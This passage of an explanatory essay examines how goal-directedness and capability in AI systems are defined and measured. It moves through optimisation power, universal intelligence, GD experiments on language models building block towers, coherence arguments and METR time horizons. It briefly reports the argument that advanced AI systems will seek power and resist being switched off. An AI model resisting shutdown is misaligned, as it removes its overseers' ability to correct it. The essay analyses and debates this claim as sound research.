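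Optimisation in this sense comes in degrees. Suppose we add a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. If we build a fence across the slope, gravity alone will leave the ball stuck behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over. The new system copes with more kinds of disturbance, but it is also fragile in a way the ball wasn't. A single changed bit in the robot's memory might switch it off, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the top. Flint thinks this second kind of change, which gives the system a new target but keeps its robustness, may point towards what we mean by an agent.

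Flint's definition allows for bad luck, but regular failure is harder to account for. A street with two friends on it tends towards a state in which they meet, and a falling cargo door is a bigger disturbance than the system can absorb. When a beginner plays chess against a master, however, the board and the two players tend towards a win for the master from almost any ordinary position, even if someone moves a few pieces around. By Flint's definition, they form an optimising system whose target is the beginner's defeat. The definition doesn't take into account that the beginner is trying to win. Flint is defining optimisation, which he says also occurs in trees, though he doesn't consider them goal-directed agents, so this isn't a mistake on his part. But we can't use his test to find out what the beginner wants.

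### Optimisation power in bits

Flint contrasts his approach with Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which looks at how unlikely the final outcome was. To calculate *optimisation power*, we rank all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total number of outcomes. Each time this fraction halves, the system's optimisation power increases by one bit.

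Suppose a maze has 64 rooms with different amounts of cheese, and a mouse prefers rooms with more.

| Where the mouse ends up | Rooms at least as good | Fraction | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best room | 1 | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| Sixteenth best | 16 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Worst room | 64 | 1 | 0 bits |

A mouse that picked a room at random would average about 1.4 bits, so a low positive score is poor evidence that a mouse was looking for cheese. A score of zero is even weaker evidence of what the mouse was trying to do, because it might have searched all day and got lost or fallen asleep in the first room it entered.

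High scores can mislead too, because any outcome scores highly for some goal (the triviality problem). If we flip a coin 30 times, whatever sequence comes up is a 30-bit success for somebody who wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's remedy, which "Agents and Devices" also uses, is to prefer goals with shorter descriptions.

The score also depends on what the outcome is compared with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, compares outcomes with what would happen by default, for example if the system did nothing. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 21. If every temperature from 0 to 40 degrees is equally likely, only one twentieth of the range is at least as close to 20, so the thermostat scores 4.3 bits. If the room would have been at 21 degrees anyway because the day is mild, the thermostat scores zero.

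A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also helps people get unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many areas, and doesn't equate it with a number of bits of optimisation in one area.

Yudkowsky also suggests measuring plans instead of results. If we know the probable consequences of every plan, we can see how few have an expected utility as high as the chosen one's. The mouse on ice has two plans, so it gets one bit for going right, even when it slips. This removes the effect of luck but not of ignorance, because he assumes that whoever does the measuring knows more than the system does. Anyone who knew about the cargo door would rank stepping off the kerb among the pedestrian's worst plans.

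### Average success over many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, address the demand for breadth. They say that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward may be for winning a game in one environment and for solving a puzzle in another. Their formula is

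Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where we add up the terms for every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more.

Suppose only two environments exist, a guessing game with a 3-bit description and chess with a 5-bit one. (Real descriptions are much longer.) A chess specialist that scores 0.2 at guessing and 1 at chess gets 0.2/8 + 1/32, or about 0.056. An all-rounder that scores 0.6 at both gets 0.6/8 + 0.6/32, or about 0.094, so it counts as more intelligent, although it would lose to the specialist at chess.

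Legg and Hutter allow for bad luck. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each one in turn. You keep every note you say yes to. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person will say yes, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Like Russell and Norvig with their pedestrian, Legg and Hutter judge the choice by what the person knew, not by the result. Their formula reflects this on average, because a world with an odd exception at the thirteenth note takes longer to describe than one without it, so the formula gives it less weight.

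The measure depends on the length of a description, which varies with the machine that runs it. A machine with a one-letter command for chess, for example, would give chess a large weight. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed that the measure is biased unless we restrict which machines we may use. The measure is also only a theoretical definition, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that we can't apply it directly to real agents. But *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the same formula still makes sense for a smaller set of environments.

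For our purposes, the bigger difficulty is that the tester chooses the goal. In an environment that rewards winning at chess, a program that is brilliant at losing would get nothing, and so would a program that was trying to win but had no talent. The frozen chess program, which pursues checkmate very well, would score badly overall because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter make the same comparison when they point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. This is reasonable as a claim about intelligence, but it would be odd to conclude that Deep Blue had been trying less hard than Kasparov to win their games.

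### Trying without succeeding

Shimi's essay *Focus* (2020) argues that competence and goal-directedness are different. AlphaGo beats people at Go but would consistently lose to AlphaZero, a stronger program. Only the opponent has changed, and Shimi sees no reason to say that AlphaGo is no longer trying to win.

He proposes to measure how closely a system's behaviour resembles an attempt, good or bad, to reach the goal:

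1. Give a reward of 1 for every state in which the system has reached the goal, and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that a learning program could arrive at while training on this reward, including the half-trained ones.
3. Find the policy in this collection that is closest to the system's own, for example by counting the situations in which the two would act differently. The smaller the difference, the greater the system's *focus* on the goal.

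Including half-trained policies allows the collection to cover beginners. But Shimi admits that it also lets in every policy, because a program that trains for no time keeps whatever policy it started with. He first suggested that the training should at least have updated the program's estimates for every state. A commenter objected that this was far too strict for Go, since a program that had visited every position would be extremely strong. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement. It is hard to see what could replace it, because the condition would have to separate a weak attempt from no attempt, which is what the measure itself is supposed to do.

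Focus can also fail to distinguish between goals. Suppose one agent in a corridor of 100 squares goes to the fiftieth square before returning to the start, and another goes to the fifty-first before returning. They act differently in only one square, so each is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. Similarly, an agent that only fetches bananas is at least as focused on the goal "fetch bananas or win at chess" as it is on fetching bananas. Shimi would give less weight to goals that many states satisfy, which helps in the banana example but not in the corridor.

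Another commenter, who had worked on a similar problem, distinguished between two limits: an agent may plan well but stop early, or plan badly but keep going for a long time. Either could produce the same poor result. If we could measure ability separately, we could tell whether a system had fallen short of its goal or of its own best performance.

### Dividing performance by ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this with a measure they call *capability-conditioned goal-directedness*, or GD:

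GD = (performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

All three quantities are averages over many attempts. A system that does everything it can scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0.

Suppose two agents have to build a tall tower, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres.

| | Random | Could reach | Reaches | GD |
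|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 15 | 19 | 17 | (17 − 15)/(19 − 15) = 0.5 |
| Second agent | 15 | 16 | 16 | (16 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 1 |

The second agent is more goal-directed, but its towers are shorter. If we gave it better eyesight, so that it could reach 19, and it still reached only 16, its GD would fall to 0.25 even though its towers hadn't changed.

Unlike the standard version of MEG, GD is negative for a system that does worse than random choice. A GD above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what the system can do. If the system's abilities give it no advantage over random choice, the formula divides by zero and GD is undefined.

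Everitt and colleagues complain that AI researchers often equate goal-directedness with task performance, and cite as examples MEG and a 2021 literature review by Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. The complaint seems unfair to Shimi, since *Focus* also argues for separating the two, but it is partly fair as a criticism of MEG, which penalises a lack of ability.

### Language models building towers

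To calculate goal-directedness, we have to know what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimated this by breaking a task into parts and testing the system on each part separately.

In the first task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. For a 9-centimetre block, a typical error is 0.9 centimetres. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error.

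The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three measurements (8.90, 10.47 and 8.41) and gave their average, 9.26, which was wrong by 0.2 centimetres. The researchers collected these errors and simulated how the model would build towers if it always measured that carefully. The simulation takes the true heights of some blocks, adds a randomly chosen error to each, and picks the two blocks that now seem tallest. The average true height of these pairs over 10,000 repetitions is the best performance that the model's abilities allow.

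In the first of three other tasks, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible. With blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 centimetres, the answer is to put the tallest one on its own. In the second, the model also has to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions turn into random ones and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The third combines measuring, planning and building.

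The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did each task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

| Task | Main result |
|---|---|
| Measure blocks and build a tall tower | No model clearly made full use of its abilities |
| Plan two equal towers | Several models made full use of them |
| Plan and build the towers | No model built perfectly, but two had very high GD |
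| Measure, plan and build | No model clearly made full use of its abilities |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. They seemed to score slightly below 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was within the margin of error. These were the newest Claude and Gemini models in the test, though eight models are too few to show whether goal-directedness rises from one generation to the next.

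The margin of error is unsurprising, because a tower of randomly chosen blocks (a GD of 0) is on average only slightly shorter than a perfect one. If the heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 centimetres, two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. The tallest pair averages 16.25 centimetres when there are three blocks to choose from and 17.5 when there are five, a difference of only 1.25 to 2.5 centimetres.

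Performance fell mostly because the models measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when the whole task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but it went ahead without doing so and built a poor tower. In another run, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and found the best pair.

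On the planning and building task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out their plans about as well as they had when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building when told exactly what to build, but did no better than the other models on the full task. GD is meant to detect this kind of gap, so both models scored lower on it.

The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. They also ran a test in which a tower of up to 15 blocks collapses partway through, and the model can rebuild it or give up. The order was again similar, except for the Gemini models. Another test counted how many times a model measured a single block, and the order was similar there too, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. However, some weaker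 models got stuck repeating the same measurement, which probably isn't persistence even though it looks like it.

Adding "really go for it" to the instructions modestly improved the towers that Gemini 2.0 Flash built in the first task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below its ability.

### What else could explain a low score?

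A model might measure less in a larger task because long conversations confuse it. To test this, the researchers gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length doesn't fully explain the loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

Poor planning is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. A model that can measure, compare and build might still not see how these steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues say that the models nearly always had the right idea, but in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Knowing when to look for a second arrangement is arguably an ability, and a model that lacks it scores as less goal-directed on GD unless one of the subtasks tests for it.

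The essay *Goal-directedness* describes Shallow Green, an imaginary chess program that knows how to win from a small store of positions. It treats its two knights as different pieces, so when it reaches one of these positions with the "wrong" knight on the board, it doesn't recognise the position and may lose. It is still playing as well as it can, given how it represents the board, but if we saw it win with the right knight, we might conclude that it had the ability to win with the wrong one and failed to use it. To score it fairly, we would have to know how it tells knights apart.

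The method can also overestimate goal-directedness, because it assumes that a model does its best in the subtasks. A model that was equally careless everywhere would seem to have low abilities and would get a GD of 1 for performing as well as those abilities predict. Everitt and colleagues think that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones, and the drop in measuring supports this. But the drop shows only that the models were more careful in the short tasks, and they could still have done less than their best there. If so, their true scores are lower than the published ones.

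GD also covers only the goal in the instructions. Companies often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that has learned to do this may stop measuring when another measurement isn't worth the time. Its GD for building tall towers would be low, although it might be doing as well as possible at building a fairly tall tower quickly. The researchers accept this and say they only wanted to know how strongly the models pursue the goal they are given.

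All the tasks involve blocks, and Everitt and colleagues want the measure tested on hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas. They also excluded models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

Arghal and colleagues also want to separate a model's goals from its abilities, but they look inside the model instead of testing subtasks. In their grid world, GPT-OSS-20B could see the whole map, so it didn't need to remember or explore.

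The model still made more mistakes as the task became harder. On 7 by 7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids. Every move was right when there were no walls, but only two thirds were right in mazes with no alternative routes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's moves depended on the problem rather than on incidental details of the layout. These results don't show whether the model pursued the goal less firmly in large mazes or just got lost.

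To find out, the researchers used probes to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity before it began to reason about its move. On average, the map placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was vague about walls. The researchers then worked out which moves would be best if this map were correct.

On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded grid. For the largest grids, about 21 in every 100 moves were wrong, and roughly 13 of those 21 were right on the decoded grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures come from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. GD could separate these two causes only if someone thought to test the model's map-reading as a subtask.

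The 58 per cent is probably too high, because some wrong moves would fit the decoded map by chance. When the goal lies diagonally across an open area, two of the four directions are equally good, so a random move has a 50 per cent chance of being right. In the mazes, where usually only one direction is right, the figure was 37 per cent, a little above the 25 per cent expected from random moves.

Another reason for caution is that the real grid generally predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded one. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of moves were right on the real grid and 90 per cent on the decoded grid. We would expect the reverse if the model were using exactly the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model represents positions only roughly, and that the probes lose information by reducing each position to a single square. When they allowed several possible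 squares for the model and the goal, the decoded maps predicted its moves better than the real grid did. However, some of this improvement is automatic, because allowing more squares makes more moves count as right.

Before the model had reasoned about its move, the probes also predicted its next five moves correctly 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. After it had reasoned, the probes were better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting sequences of five or more moves.

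None of this proves that the model uses the map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues tried to test this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers.

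## In theory, do more capable agents reach their goals more reliably?

A language model with a better picture of its grid should reach the goal square more often, provided that it is trying to get there. People who say that more capable agents reach their goals more reliably may mean something like this, but they may also mean something weaker or much stronger:

- *The definitional claim:* "capable" means good at reaching goals, so a more capable system reaches them more reliably. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has this built in.
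- *The fixed-task claim:* if two systems have the same goal and attempt the same tasks, the more capable one succeeds more often.
- *The consistency claim:* as systems become more capable, they come to pursue goals more consistently, with less behaviour that wastes or undoes their own work.

Defining more capable agents as those that reach their goals more often doesn't show that they will pursue the same goals consistently. Suppose we rank mice by how often they get the cheese and call the top mouse the most capable. That mouse gets the cheese most often by definition, but we can't infer from this whether it will still go for the cheese when there is also a wheel to run on.

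The fixed-task claim is more substantive, but it needs a condition. More capability raises the best performance a system can achieve, but the system may not achieve it. For example, better eyesight didn't improve the tower builder's towers.

The consistency claim is about what systems try to do, so it needs an argument of its own. The best-known one comes from decision theory. (The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed the opposite, that smarter systems behave less coherently.)

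### The coherence argument

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts with circular preferences. Suppose Ann prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a mushroom pizza, and she will pay one cent to swap any pizza for one she prefers.

1. She pays a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple.
2. She pays a cent to swap pineapple for onion.
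3. She pays a cent to swap onion for mushroom.

Ann now has the pizza she started with and three cents less. If the trader keeps going, Ann will lose all her money one cent at a time. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function fits her choices, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion. If she preferred onion to mushroom instead, she would stop after two swaps with the pizza she likes best.

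Ann has followed a *dominated strategy*, which means that another available strategy was better in some way she cares about and worse in none. The coherence argument generalises from her case:

1. If we cannot represent a system as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

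People who use this argument often add that such systems will look goal-directed, seek power and resist attempts to switch them off.

The move from pizzas to expected utility relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

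- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Ann breaks this rule.
- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same holds for any other odds.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

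### Does the conclusion rule anything out?

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah accepts that the arguments show how to reason well about a goal one already has, but objects that their conclusion is compatible with any behaviour. For example, a robot whose motors follow a random number generator will twitch at random. Because of the triviality problem, we can still find a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. By that function's standard, the robot never follows a dominated strategy, yet nobody would call it goal-directed.

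We can even defend Ann this way, since she might enjoy swapping pizzas. Someone who goes for a walk and comes home is back where they started and more tired, but has not made a mistake. The walk looks irrational if preferences can only be about where things end up. But if preferences can be about whole histories, no sequence of trades shows that anyone's preferences are circular. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah, but treats the issue as more complicated than he does.

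Limiting utility functions to simple ones does not fully solve the problem either. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* mentions an agent that searches through its possible actions and picks one whose name begins with the letter A. This agent maximises a simple, consistent utility function without trying to bring about any particular outcome.

One of several replies, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, concedes that Shah's argument is technically sound but claims it overlooks that a system will seem goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is *useful*. This is plausible, because a utility function that lists every twitch doesn't help anyone predict the next one. But we would still need a reason to think that capable systems have utility functions we could use for prediction.

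Training may give us a reason to expect systems to care about outcomes. Developers usually reward a system for results, and a system that runs in circles gets fewer of them. Training should therefore remove a preference for running in circles, along with most other preferences about histories. This is a good argument, but it depends on how developers train systems and not on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which would also hold for systems trained to twitch.

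Grace (2021) defends a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that a system that already cares about some outcomes loses some of what it cares about whenever its preferences conflict, so it has a reason to remove the conflict. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that there may be such pressure, but says that it could be very weak and that the system may need to be somewhat goal-directed to begin with. The pressure presumably depends on how much the system loses by being inconsistent. Ann loses money only if someone offers her the right swaps in the right order, and otherwise she could keep her circular preferences for life.

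### Do the theorems support the argument?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, written under the name EJT, he reviewed the results people cite for the premise and found that none of them states it.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | If preferences meet certain conditions, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility | Any mention of dominated strategies |
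| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability may accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

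Money pumps like Ann's do connect preferences to losses. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a money-pump argument for each of the four conditions. But Thornley points out that these arguments depend on further assumptions about how agents choose. He also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions rely on completeness, so that is the condition he mainly criticizes.

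His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may not prefer either one. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make you prefer that pot. But you may still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case you have a *preferential gap* and your preferences are incomplete.

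The money pump for completeness has two stages. First you can take the egg or go on. If you go on, you can take the album or the same egg with a one-dollar fee. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might go on. You don't prefer the album to the egg with the fee, so you might then take the egg and pay the fee. You would then have paid a dollar for an egg you could have had for nothing.

But you can avoid this by taking the album at the second stage, which doesn't go against any of your preferences. Ann, by contrast, can stop the swaps only by refusing a pizza she prefers to the one she is holding. Thornley proposes a general policy of never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. He argues that this protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences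 are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter objected that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of establishing coherence arguments, and that his title is wrong. Whether the title is wrong seems to depend partly on what "coherence theorem" means. If it means any result showing that avoiding some kind of loss requires some kind of consistency, then the Dutch book results qualify.

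A better reply is that Thornley's agent can be hard to tell from a maximiser. Once you have turned down the free egg, you will always take the album over the egg with the fee, as if you preferred the album. But the resemblance may not last from one occasion to the next, since you could take the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday without ever suffering an avoidable loss. So being good at avoiding such losses doesn't establish the consistency claim.

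Even a perfect maximiser of expected utility may not be reliable. Suppose it can choose between something worth 9 for certain and a one-in-ten chance of something worth 100. The gamble has an expected utility of 10, so the maximiser takes it and gets nothing nine times out of ten.

### What success at many goals requires

A more recent theorem starts from success instead of preferences. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot be good at a wide range of long tasks without learning how its environment works.

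The environment has a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability, and the agent can always see which state it is in. There are at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses the next action based on a goal and the history so far.

Goals consist of stages, and a goal may offer alternative ways to achieve it. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The number of stages in the longest alternative is the goal's *depth*. An agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54 per cent of the time on a goal where the best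 possible policy would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

Now let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that we can estimate *P* from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

Together these estimates form a *world model*, which is enough to simulate the environment. For the mouse on ice, which lands where it chose to go with probability 0.75, the formula gives:

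| Depth of goals (*n*) | δ | Largest error in estimating 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

The agent in the last row may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, but it does so on goals so long that its policy must still contain an accurate estimate.

### How to read a model from choices

The proof works by asking the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose the mouse has to choose to go right from the middle square 20 times, returning to the middle after each move. We give it the goal of *either* landing on the right at most *r* times *or* landing there more than *r* times. It must start with a step to the left to bet on "at most *r*", or to the right to bet on "more than *r*". Then we change *r* and ask again.

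| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 79% | More than *r* |
| 14 | 38% | 62% | More than *r* |
| 15 | 59% | 41% | At most *r* |
| 16 | 77% | 23% | At most *r* |

A perfect mouse switches bets at 15, which gives the probability we wanted, 15/20 = 0.75. If δ = 0.3, the mouse may take the worse bet when *r* is 15, because that bet's 41 per cent chance of winning is just over 0.7 times the better bet's 59 per cent. It might then switch at 16, and we would estimate 0.80. More repetitions narrow the range of possible estimates, so we can recover a more accurate model from deeper goals.

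The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues proved separately that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the policy is perfect. To land on the right in a single move, the mouse needs to know which choice is more likely to work, but not how likely.

They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the models' average error still shrank with goal depth at about the rate the formula predicts.

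*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully see. For the proof to hold, an agent that chooses at random has to be more than half as good as the best policy. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the two bets, and the odds could not be inferred from its choices. The paper also shows that the proof needs only goals with two alternatives.

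In a hidden environment, even if all states look the same to the agent, it can do as well as possible on these goals by placing the right bet and then moving at random until it has finished. It may reach its goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the proof for hidden environments assumes no penalty for taking a long time, and that the result might be false with one. The model that the theorem guarantees may therefore amount to knowing some odds, which is less than most people mean by understanding an environment.

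### A model does not guarantee success

The theorem shows that an agent that reliably succeeds at many goals must have a world model, but not that having a world model makes an agent reliable. Richens and colleagues say that an agent could learn a good model and still perform badly because it makes mistakes in planning. They also stress that their proof shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

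The theorem supports a condition on the fixed-task claim, which is that a system must keep learning about its environment to keep getting better at a wide range of long tasks. The theorem does not show that capable agents develop stable goals, because the tester chooses every goal and the agent pursues whichever one it receives.

Competence here is also relative to the best possible policy. Even a mouse that follows that policy will fail about four times in five if told to land on the right *exactly* 15 times out of 20. Richens and colleagues add that an agent isn't guaranteed to succeed at long tasks if nobody can learn how its environment works. If the world is unpredictable enough, greater capability will make an agent only slightly more reliable.

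The theorem covers new goals in the same environment. Adapting to changes in the environment is harder still. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt (2024) found that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned what causes what. If two things always occur together, an agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other, until somebody changes one of them. So a system can be reliable at any task in a familiar factory and fail when someone rearranges the machines.

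### Long tasks hide progress

Richens and colleagues say that planning for longer goals takes a more accurate model because errors compound over time. The effect is large even when each step is simple. If the steps are independent and a single failure fails the task, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
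|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37 to 90 per cent. The longest task it can finish half the time also becomes about ten times longer, increasing from 69 steps to 693. The improvement looks tiny if we test only single steps.

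Improvements in weaker systems are hard to see on long tasks. If a developer halves the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent per step, success on a 100-step task rises from 0.003 to 0.6 per cent, so anyone who looks only at whether tasks get finished will see a system that almost always fails, both before and after. A steady gain in capability can therefore look like no gain for years and then like a sudden leap, even if the fixed-task claim is true throughout.

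The steps of a real task are rarely independent. A system that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes raises its success rate per step from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, even though it makes just as many mistakes. Mistakes can also cluster in a few tasks. Suppose a system misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. It gets 99 per cent of its steps right, like the system in the second row, but it finishes 99 per cent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent. To predict success on long tasks, we need to know how common errors are, how they are spread out, and whether the system can recover from them.

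### When more ability could mean less reliability

**Harder tasks.** People give better systems harder work. Suppose an old system handles only easy tasks and succeeds at 95 per cent of them. Its replacement succeeds at 98 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones, and its users give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 79 per cent, so users see it fail about four times as often as the old system, even though it is better at easy tasks. Comparing overall success rates could easily mislead someone here, but the drop doesn't contradict the fixed-task claim, because the tasks have changed.

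Gaining options can make an agent less reliable if it chooses imperfectly. A perfect chooser never loses by gaining an option, because it can ignore it. Suppose a system has one method that works 90 per cent of the time, and we give it ten new tools that each work only half the time. On any occasion, each tool has a 5 per cent chance of looking better than the old method. If these chances are independent, at least one tool will look better on about 40 per cent of occasions, and the system will use it. The system can now do more things, but its success rate falls to about 74 per cent because its judgement has not improved enough to reject the worse tools.

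**Conflicting aims.** If we measure reliability against only one of a system's goals, a system that gets better at balancing all of them can seem less reliable. A mouse that cannot see well runs straight to the cheese. With better eyesight, it may notice a cat near the cheese and stay away. It then gets the cheese less often but is better at staying alive, which it may care about more.

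## Do more capable AI systems reach goals more reliably in practice?

We can test the fixed-task claim by giving the same tasks to systems of different ability and counting how often each succeeds. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, does this with language models that can run programs and use other software tools.

### Task lengths at 50 and 80 per cent success

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page the group keeps up to date, gives a *time horizon* for each model. This is the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed a given share of the time. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

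METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and measures a task's length by the average time of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives some of the 50 per cent horizons:

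| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of about 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 80 per cent horizon has also grown, from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Mythos, according to Ramez Naam's reading of METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

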